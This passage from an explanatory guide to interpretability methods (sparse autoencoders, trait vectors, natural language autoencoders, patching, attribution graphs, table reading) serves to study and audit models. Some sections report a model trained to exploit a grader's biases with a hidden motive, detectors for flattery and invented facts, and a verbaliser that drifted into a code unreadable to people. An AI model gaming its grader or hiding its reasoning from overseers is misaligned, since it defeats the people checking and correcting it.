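In a common version, each feature *i* has a detector *e*ᵢ, a threshold *c*ᵢ and a direction *d*ᵢ. The network first calculates the strength of every feature in the activation *a*, then adds up the directions in proportion to those strengths:

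strength *f*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ · *a* − *c*ᵢ, or 0 if that is negative

reconstruction *â* = sum of *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ over all features

Training adjusts the detectors, thresholds and directions to reduce

loss = ||*a* − *â*||² + λ × (sum of all *f*ᵢ)

where ||*a* − *â*||² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and λ determines how heavily to penalise the use of features.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1.8, 2.4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two features, with strengths of 1.8 and 2.4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 3. The strengths add up to 4.2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the penalty favours using the third feature alone. Real sparse autoencoders likewise have many more features than an activation has numbers.

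Training produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages in which it was strongest and guesses what they have in common. The user then sees labels and strengths, such as "missed deadlines: 3.1; commercial contracts: 1.8".

A feature's label is an interpretation, though people often mistake it for a fact about the feature. If the feature's strongest passages were all complaints about late parcels, "missed deadlines" would be a reasonable label, but the feature might respond to any complaint. Someone can test this with complaints about other things and with polite mentions of missed deadlines. Labels based only on the strongest passages are also of little help in interpreting a weak activation.

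A sparse autoencoder may lack the feature an investigator needs, and the gap is hard to notice. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in an automatic grader. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them. Investigators in earlier work had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, which included documents describing the grader's biases. The features a sparse autoencoder learns therefore depend partly on the text used to train it, and someone looking for an unknown problem doesn't know which text to include.

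### Trait vectors

Someone who already knows which behaviour to look for can use a simpler method, the trait vector. This is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the behaviour and when it shows the opposite. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such vectors to track flattery and the tendency to make up facts, among other traits.

To build a vector for flattery, the researcher collects replies that the model gave under instructions to flatter the user and others that it gave under instructions to be candid. The researcher averages the activations at one layer for each set and subtracts:

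*b* = mean activation for flattering replies − mean activation for candid replies

The score of a new activation *a* is its length in the direction of *b*:

*s* = *a* · *b* / ||*b*||

where ||*b*|| is the length of *b*. With two numbers, suppose the flattering replies average (4, 5) and the candid ones (1, 1). Then *b* is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Suppose a new reply to the buyer has the activation (2, 6). Its score is

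*s* = (2 × 3 + 6 × 4) / 5 = 30 / 5 = 6

This number is useful mainly in comparison with other scores. By the same formula, the average flattering reply scores 6.4 and the average candid reply scores 1.4, so the new reply is much closer to the flattering ones. The scores are not probabilities, and a score of zero wouldn't mean that a reply is neutral.

An activation of (6, 3) would also score 6, because (6 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 6. Differences at right angles to *b* don't affect the score, so two replies with the same score may have little else in common.

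The vector measures whatever differed between the two sets of replies, which may include more than the trait it is named after. If the flattering replies were also longer and more cheerful, a cheerful but honest reply may score high. The researcher can reduce this problem by matching the sets for length and tone, and can also test the vector on other kinds of reply. That test matters because a detector can do much worse on unfamiliar material, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did on unfamiliar types of lie.

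Even a vector for a simple concept contains much that has little effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept by taking the activation for "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part that the Jacobian lens could describe and a remainder. The remainder accounted for about 93 per cent of the variance, but replacing it with another concept's remainder put that concept among the model's five most likely answers only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when they swapped the part the lens could describe.

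### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation and writes a description. The reconstructor takes only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If *h* is the original activation and *z* the description, the training loss is

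loss = average of ||*h* − reconstructor(*z*)||²

over many activations and descriptions. Nobody can write down the correct description of an activation, so the accuracy of the reconstruction takes its place as the measure of success.

The copies can't do this at the start, because they have never received an activation from a middle layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training them on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text leading up to a token, the verbaliser learned to produce that summary from the token's activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The main training then repeats these steps:

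1. Run ordinary text through the original model, which stays unchanged, and collect a batch of activations from one layer.
2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into an activation, and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error.
5. Adjust the verbaliser so that descriptions with smaller errors become more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier style.

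Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, adjusts the verbaliser using the negative of the squared error as the reward.

The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / average of ||*h* − mean activation||²

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The initial training on summaries brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. If the average squared distance from the mean were 0.50, a rise from 0.35 to 0.70 would mean that the loss fell from 0.325 to 0.15. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the score, so the gains slow down as training continues.

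The reader sees a few short paragraphs about one token at one layer. For instance, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit". But the same description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the method for general readers, uses this quotation as its example of an invented detail.

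The verbaliser's descriptions often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about particular names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified the theme but also named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

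The researchers also compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in earlier ones. Neighbouring tokens draw on nearly the same preceding text, so a real theme should show up in most of their activations, while the verbaliser writes each description separately and may invent a different detail each time. If eight of ten descriptions from Halden's record mention unreliable deliveries and one mentions a factory fire, the buyer should take the delivery problem seriously and check the record for the fire. Repetition doesn't prove a claim, though, because all ten descriptions come from the same verbaliser and may share its biases.

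The buyer can check the record for a fire, but can't check in a similar way whether the model distrusts the supplier, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was computing. The researchers measured accuracy only for claims about the input text, and the advice to trust repeated themes may or may not apply to claims about the model's reasoning.

Training results show that a description can be false even when the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. In early experiments without the initial summaries, some verbalisers learned to write garbled text even as the fraction of variance explained went up. The verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a code that readers couldn't understand. The final versions don't seem to depend on such a code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. But their descriptions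 still made false claims about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, even though the reconstructions became much better.

A false claim can help the reconstructor. If the text is about Korean history, naming a Korean chronicle points the reconstructor towards the right subject, even if the text never mentioned that chronicle. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a false but related claim increased the error more than removing an unrelated one. Removing a true claim increased it most, so the change in error partly reflects whether a claim is true, but too unreliably to check individual claims. The score applies to the description as a whole, so an invented detail that does not affect the reconstruction is not penalized.

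Descriptions also depend on the chosen layer. For the model that exploited its grader's biases, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned those biases, sometimes by the name of the invented study that listed them. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not the grader. Reading several layers takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 100-token prompt at just one layer would require generating tens of thousands of tokens.

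### How legible are the models?

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders both add a second, trained system between the reader and the model. Researchers disagree about whether this is necessary.

The case for sparse autoencoders is that single neurons, the units inside a layer, are often hard to interpret. Each neuron produces one number, which scales a fixed list of numbers that is added to the token's activation. Early researchers hoped to understand models by finding out what each neuron responded to, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents them with overlapping combinations of neurons. If this is right, researchers can't identify the concepts by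 reading single neurons and need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate them.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of message that were not in the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

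That is strong evidence about a task with labelled examples. Supporters can fairly reply that sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for finding things nobody has thought to label. But in the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, access to a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help AI agents identify the model's hidden motive. That autoencoder was trained only on general text, which is a realistic condition for an investigator who doesn't know what the problem is.

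In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that neurons were readable all along. He writes that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition, including a circuit he had helped to find in the image model InceptionV1 in 2019. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with standard improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

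That figure is for an image model. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks many of the apparently unrelated jobs are natural extensions of one. For instance, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain that letter sequence.

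He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. Counting weaker activations brings in more loosely related material. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages, and someone has to decide whether that still counts as a single function. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different tools, models and definitions, so the increase from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure how much more readable models have become.

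Several researchers objected to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata stretches the meaning of "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

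In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the neurons of another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using this description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage.

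These results support Cammarata, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. The 95 per cent comes from distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is much easier than distinguishing them from passages on a similar subject. The 2.9 per cent is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so it could hide larger errors on the few tokens where a calculation matters. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

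Even if each neuron is readable, the number of neurons is a problem too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token because it has far more of them. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, keeping the strongest 7.8 per cent still leaves 320 neurons in each layer for every token. For a 100-token prompt, that is 32,000 activations per layer, each of which might need a description.

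Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a neuron's function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the activation. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's inputs seem unrelated, but its output is the same each time. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

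This makes neurons look tidier, but an output that is easy to name may still explain little. When the "John" neuron is active, we know that the model has become more likely to write "John", but not why. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no such training, which helps when nobody has labelled examples, but for a known problem the trained classifier usually works better, as it did at Google DeepMind.

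Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone might be able to name nearly every column in a large spreadsheet but not follow the formulas that produce the total. Cammarata's evidence suggests that far more of a language model's columns have usable names than researchers believed in 2023. We learn much less from it about the formulas, which a buyer would need to understand why the model rejected Halden.

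### Present is not the same as used

Even a perfectly accurate readout would show only what information an activation contains, and the model may not use that information for its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For each passage, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name the language, to answer a question that depended on it, to continue the text, or to say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readout during all four tasks.

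The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. For those two tasks, the word in the readout had no detectable influence on the result. Although the Jacobian lens is designed around cause and effect, it could not reveal this by itself, because it measures an activation's average effect across many texts, and that effect may be absent in a particular case.

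A model can also use information that a method doesn't show. In another test, the model continued passages with a fixed line width and broke its lines at about the right place. It must have tracked the length in some form, but no numbers appeared in the lens's readout. Numbers did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long the lines were.

If a colleague with access to the model finds "Germany" in the activations just before the model rejects Halden, the buyer has learned very little. The record gives the supplier's country, so the model very likely kept some trace of it. The paired-input test can show whether changing the country in the record changes the answer. To find out whether that particular trace matters, someone has to alter it inside the model and see whether the rejection becomes a renewal.

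## Experiments that change a model's internal state

Anyone with a model's weights can alter an activation. Software pauses the model at a chosen layer and token, overwrites the activation's numbers, and then runs the remaining layers. Choosing the new numbers is harder, because a random change may do nothing, or may garble the answer without revealing how the model reached it.

### Copying an activation from another run

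Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with activations saved from a different run of the same model. The Eiffel Tower example from Lincroft and colleagues needs three runs. The first uses the Eiffel Tower prompt to save its activations. The second uses the Colosseum prompt to record the normal answer. The third uses the Colosseum prompt again, with one activation from the first run copied in.

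In one example, copying the layer-20 activation for "Tower" changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that replacing the activation was enough to change the answer in that prompt, but not that the model always uses this activation to recall a landmark's city, or that no other activation would have worked.

The experiment also doesn't identify what in the activation made the difference, because the patch copies thousands of numbers at once. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for this activation, so the activation may have carried information about the city, the country or the landmark. Patching the same activation into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" would help distinguish these possibilities. If the answer became "France", the activation must have carried more than the name of a city.

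An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues take it to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. But the copied activation may have contained that information, and other tokens may still have carried enough about the Colosseum to outweigh it. The buyer had the same problem when two fields in Halden's record both revealed the late deliveries.

Some successful patches show nothing about how the model works. The last token's activation after the last layer determines the scores for the next token, so copying it from the Eiffel Tower run always produces "Paris". Researchers therefore repeat the patch at every layer and token, which takes 800 patches for a ten-token prompt in an 80-layer model, and look for a pattern. If patches on the landmark's name work only up to a certain layer, and patches on the last token work only after it, the model probably moves the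 information from the name to the last token at about that layer. Repeating the experiment with other landmarks shows whether the pattern is specific to one pair of prompts.

Comparing hundreds of patches requires a finer measure than whether the answer changed. Let *D* be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". A common measure is

effect = (*D* after the patch − *D* for the Colosseum) / (*D* for the Eiffel Tower − *D* for the Colosseum)

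An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change *D*, and 1 means that it raised *D* to its value in the Eiffel Tower run. Suppose *D* is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run and −5 in the Colosseum run. A patch that raises *D* from −5 to 1 has an effect of 6/9, or 0.67, and changes the model's answer to "Paris". A patch that raises it only to −2 has an effect of 0.33, even though the model still answers "Rome".

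The same method could test whether the representation of "Germany" in the activations affects Halden's rejection. A colleague with access to the model would run it on the record once with Germany and once with France, then copy the activation for the country from the France run into the Germany run. If the rejection became a renewal, changing that activation would be enough to change the decision.

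### Steering a planned rhyme

Steering adds a direction to an activation instead of replacing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to check a description from their natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turns an activation into words and back. Claude Opus 4.6 had read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. If the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changing that plan should change the next line.

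The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

Δ = reconstruction of the edited description − reconstruction of the original

The subtraction removes much of what the two descriptions share, such as the invented white jacket. The researchers then added this direction to the model's real activation *h*:

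new *h* = *h* + α × ||*h*|| × Δ / ||Δ||

The factor α sets the size of the change relative to the length of the activation *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an α of 0.4 adds a step of length 2. If Δ points in the positive direction along the first coordinate, the new activation is (5, 4).

They made this change at one layer and only at the line break. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" without the change, and one version of the line with it was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the change was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often.

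The disappearance of "rabbit" is weak evidence by itself, because any large disturbance might disrupt a plan. The appearance of "mouse" is much stronger evidence, because the word doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and the model had little reason to choose it without the edit. The description therefore contained something that affected the next line, although the researchers didn't test the parts they left unchanged.

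The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that reconstruction may not fully preserve it. In any of these cases, the description would have captured only part of how the model planned its rhyme.

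### Building an attribution graph

Patching works best when the experimenter already has a particular component in mind. An attribution graph can help find one, because it traces an output token back to the features that led to it. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that builds these graphs for open-weight models with up to 14 billion weights.

The method starts with a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, a network called a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train it to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. It must do this with a small number of active features, which people or other models can then label.

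For one prompt, the software holds the model's attention fixed, so that every token keeps drawing on the same earlier tokens in the same proportions. It also fixes the rescaling between layers. The direct influence of feature *j* on a later feature *i* then becomes a simple product:

influence = *f*ⱼ × (*d*ⱼ · *e*ᵢ)

As in a sparse autoencoder, *f*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, *d*ⱼ is the direction it adds and *e*ᵢ is the detector of feature *i*. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 3 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and a "Texas" feature has detector (1, 0.5). The dot product of the direction and the detector is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so "Dallas" contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to "Texas". The full calculation also includes the fixed attention and rescaling between the two features.

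These influences are exact for the substitute but only estimates for the model, because the transcoder's predictions are imperfect. The software adds an unlabelled error node to the graph to represent the difference between the real output and the prediction. It then prunes the graph, which is too dense to read in full. The settings in Hanna and colleagues' example keep enough features to account for 80 per cent of the influence, and enough links to account for 95 per cent. A person labels the remaining features and groups those that seem to do the same job.

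The finished graph is a hypothesis, which the researcher checks by changing features inside the model. Hanna and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The graph contained a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". A second graph, for the same sentence about Oakland, contained a group for California. They suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, strengthened the California ones and compared the probabilities of the next token:

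| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | below 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | below 0.036 | 0.112 |

Changing the model's internal representation of the state from Texas to California made it answer with California's capital. This is good evidence that the model can get from Dallas to Austin through a representation of the state. If it had merely associated the two cities, the change should not have produced that answer.

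But the intervention was very strong. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength, in layers 16 to 21. The result shows that these features can control which capital the model names, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contributed to the original 0.441. Setting the Texas features to zero would test that more directly.

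They also tested a Spanish prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they reversed the Spanish features throughout the text, the model continued in English. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the model kept writing fluent Spanish after they replaced "Spanish" with "French". The models and methods differed, so the results don't conflict.

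### What attribution graphs leave out

The share of a model's computation that attribution graphs miss varies with the prompt, the transcoders and the amount of pruning. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. The Anthropic researchers who developed the method reported in 2025 that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

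Error nodes account for some of the missing computation. If most of the influence on an answer comes from them, an explanation based on the labelled features may be plausible but cover only a minor part of the process. Pruning at a setting of 80 per cent also hides up to a fifth of the influence that the software calculated.

The treatment of attention is a bigger problem for anyone interested in structured input. A graph can show that information from a table cell contributed to the answer, but the method takes attention's selection of that cell as given. It doesn't explain how the model found the right cell among hundreds, which the buyer would want to know.

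Long records also make the method harder to use. The number of active features grows with the length of the input, and each graph explains only one output token of one prompt. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many such graphs into an account of how a model performs a task. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most studies of this kind have covered toy tasks and required a lot of manual work. A graph for Halden's rejection, which follows several pages of data and reasoning, would be much harder to build and read than the one for "Austin".

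### How a model ties a value to its supplier

Researchers have learned more about structured input by patching models on simple lookup tasks. Here is a table with two invented suppliers:

```
| Supplier | Payment terms | Late deliveries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Halden Fasteners | 45 days | 3 |
| Brack Supplies | 30 days | 0 |
```

To report how often Brack was late, a model has to link each number to the right supplier, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using short texts, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand.

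They proposed that the model attaches an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and each country. Alice and France share a tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's tag. In the activations, the tag is simply added to the representation of the word:

activation for "France" = representation of France + Alice's tag

If so, subtracting Alice's tag from "France" and adding Bob's, while doing the reverse to "Thailand", should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags from 500 examples and tried this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original text. Guessing would score about 0.5.

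| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Scores near 0 mean that the model almost always gave the other person's country. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and random changes of the same size had no effect. Shifting the apparent positions of the names past each other hardly changed the answers, so the tags did not simply record a word's position in the text.

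Tags estimated from other tasks also worked. With three people, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for guessing. This suggests a fairly general mechanism that could also apply to suppliers and late deliveries. But the texts were short and artificial, with only two or three pairs, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task for which the model used a different method.

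### Finding one entry in a long list

A real supplier list is much longer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on lists of up to 20 entries. They designed pairs of prompts so that different ways of retrieving an answer would lead to different results after a patch. For example, one prompt said what each of four people loves and then asked about Tim. Another combined the same names and foods differently and asked about Ann:

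| Question about | First entry | Second entry | Third entry | Fourth entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea |
| Ann | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea |

They copied the last token's activation from the run about Ann into the run about Tim, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer reveals what the activation contained:

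| Answer after the patch | What the activation contained |
|---|---|
| Jam | The position of the entry, here the second |
| Ale | The name in the question, Ann |
| Pie | A pointer to the word "pie" itself |

Models used all three kinds of information. They relied mainly on position for the first and last entries in a list, but in the middle of a 20-entry list, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the small Gemma model's behaviour. There, position tended to narrow the choice to a group of neighbouring entries, and the name or pointer helped the model pick the right one.

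The researchers then wrote a formula that combined the three and predicted the model's probabilities after a patch. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored about 0.95. A version that used only position scored 0.44, worse than giving every entry the same probability.

The order of the fields affects which information a model can use, because attention covers only the current and earlier text. In "Halden Fasteners: 3", the activation for "3" can contain the supplier's name, so a question about Halden can lead the model directly to that activation. The activation for "Halden" can't contain the "3" that follows, so answering "Which supplier was late three times?" requires the pointer. Putting the number before the name would reverse this. The experiments don't establish whether one order is more accurate for supplier records, but a buyer could easily test that without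 examining the model's internals.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the entries. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first entry, and retrieval by name weakened. They suggest this may explain why models tend to miss facts in the middle of long texts.

### Counting bars to find a cell

In a table, the model has to find a column as well as a row. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (2026), using 500 synthetic Markdown tables of 4 to 20 rows and columns. The cells held random words, so a model could not answer from memory. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that answered about 90 per cent of the questions correctly.

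The patches worked in different places at different depths. Applied to the question "How many late deliveries did Brack have in 2025?", the account would be:

1. In layers 1 to 16, the model matches "Brack" and "late deliveries" in the question with the same words in the table.
2. In layers 17 to 23, it finds the cell where Brack's row meets the third column.
3. From layer 24 onwards, it passes the "0" in that cell to the last token, ready to become the answer.

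The model seems to find the row by name. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and Zhang and colleagues identified 20 that linked the row name in the question to the same name in the table. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 94.4 to 5.2 per cent. Switching off the 20 heads that did most to link the question to the column heading reduced it by only 6.6 percentage points, compared with 13.8 points for 20 randomly chosen heads.

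For columns, the model appears to count the vertical bars. The researchers trained simple probes to read the column number from activations. The probes worked well at the bars from the earliest layers, but at the words in the cells only after layer 15. The number rose by one with each column and returned to zero at the end of the row.

Zhang and colleagues used patching to confirm that this count matters. They rearranged a table so that the target cell moved, then restored the outputs of selected attention heads from the original run. Restoring heads chosen for tracking the column at the bars had an effect of 0.958, close to the maximum of a full reversal, compared with 0.025 for heads chosen for tracking it at the cells' contents.

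Adding a direction to the model's activations could also steer it from one column to another. This worked less evenly than the paper's word "precise" implies. The effect was 1.079 with a direction for four columns to the right, but 0.367 with one for four columns to the left.

If other models count in this way, a stray bar should cause errors. If the buyer writes Brack's payment terms as "30|60 days", the row gains an extra bar, its third cell contains "60 days", and the model may give this as the number of late deliveries. An empty cell should do less harm as long as its bars remain, which may partly explain why merged cells made so little difference in Kim and colleagues' test of Markdown tables. The buyer can check both predictions without access to the model's internals.

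Other research supports parts of this account. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports features that track the row and column numbers of Markdown tables. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that when the models they studied read ordinary sentences, they represented each combination of an entity and a relation, such as Halden and its payment terms, as a cell in a grid-like internal space. Patching that space changed the models' answers. A model may therefore build something like a table even when it receives prose. That would fit Eliav's finding that models recalled single facts equally well from prose and tables up to 64,000 tokens, although nobody has tested the connection.

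Counting probably doesn't fully explain how models read tables. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the probes recovered column numbers less accurately as tables grew. But *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a model that could find one column among as many as 60 others and copy it almost perfectly. The same model struggled to make predictions that required combining about 30 columns, so its difficulty was in using the values rather than finding them.

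### How much of the format effect this explains

These experiments identify steps at which a format could plausibly help or hinder a model. They don't show that any of those steps caused a measured difference in scores between two formats, such as Haiku's sharp drop on plain text.

Sclar and colleagues, whose experiments with punctuation and spacing found large swings in accuracy, also examined the activations just before the model's answer. From these, a classifier could identify which of ten formats LLaMA-2-7B had received at least 98 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy also tended to differ more between formats that were easier to tell apart, though the correlation was only moderate. Some trace of the format was bound to remain in the activations because the model received different tokens, and detecting that trace doesn't show that it caused any wrong answers.

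*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared HTML with Markdown more directly. Across 16 models, attention typically covered the whole table in the early layers, then narrowed to the relevant cells in the middle layers. HTML spread attention more widely than Markdown in the early layers, perhaps because of its many tags, but the activations for the two formats became more alike in later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models can handle both formats.

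That explanation for why two formats score alike is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they sometimes differ. Accuracy with HTML and Markdown was usually within one or two points, and most of the differences were small enough to be chance. The largest difference in the main comparison was four points, for Llama-3.1-8B with step-by-step reasoning. The evidence that the activations converge is a visual map of them, which is much weaker evidence than a successful patch.

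Blocking attention to the table in either the first or the second quarter of the layers lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. In 53 per cent of Llama's wrong answers to lookup questions and 74 per cent of Qwen's, the model failed to focus on the correct cell in the middle layers. In the rest, the correct cell was among those that received the most attention, so a format that makes cells easier to find can't prevent all mistakes.

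The order of a table can also disturb this focus. *The Power of Order* (2026) examines a table whose rows and columns had been rearranged to make a model fail. The model's attention to the cell naming the right competition fell to less than a quarter of its former level, and its attention to the correct attendance figure fell to less than a third. But this is one example, chosen because the model got it wrong, and the drop in attention may not have caused the error.

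A direct test would start with questions that an open-weight model answers correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. In McMillan's tests, for example, Llama 4 Maverick scored 71 per cent with Markdown and 51 per cent with JSON. Researchers could copy activations for the relevant fields from the Markdown runs into the JSON runs, then measure accuracy again on all the questions. If accuracy rose from 51 to 61 per cent, those activations would account for half the gap. Researchers would have to copy activations only from the data fields, because a late activation from the end of the Markdown prompt would already contain the correct answer.

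## Interpretability tools that need little or no programming

Researchers would have to write code to copy activations from Markdown runs into JSON runs. Several websites offer simpler experiments in which the user types a prompt and clicks on the result. The table compares them as of late 2026. Neuronpedia has several rows because its functions cover different models.

| Tool | Question it answers | Models | Own prompts | Skill and cost | Likeliest misreading |
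|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia: feature search | Which labelled features respond to this text? | Dozens of open models | Yes | Beginner; free | Treating a label as a fact |
| Neuronpedia: steering | What changes if I strengthen or weaken a feature? | Selected open models | Yes | Some trial and error; free | Assuming the model normally relies on that feature |
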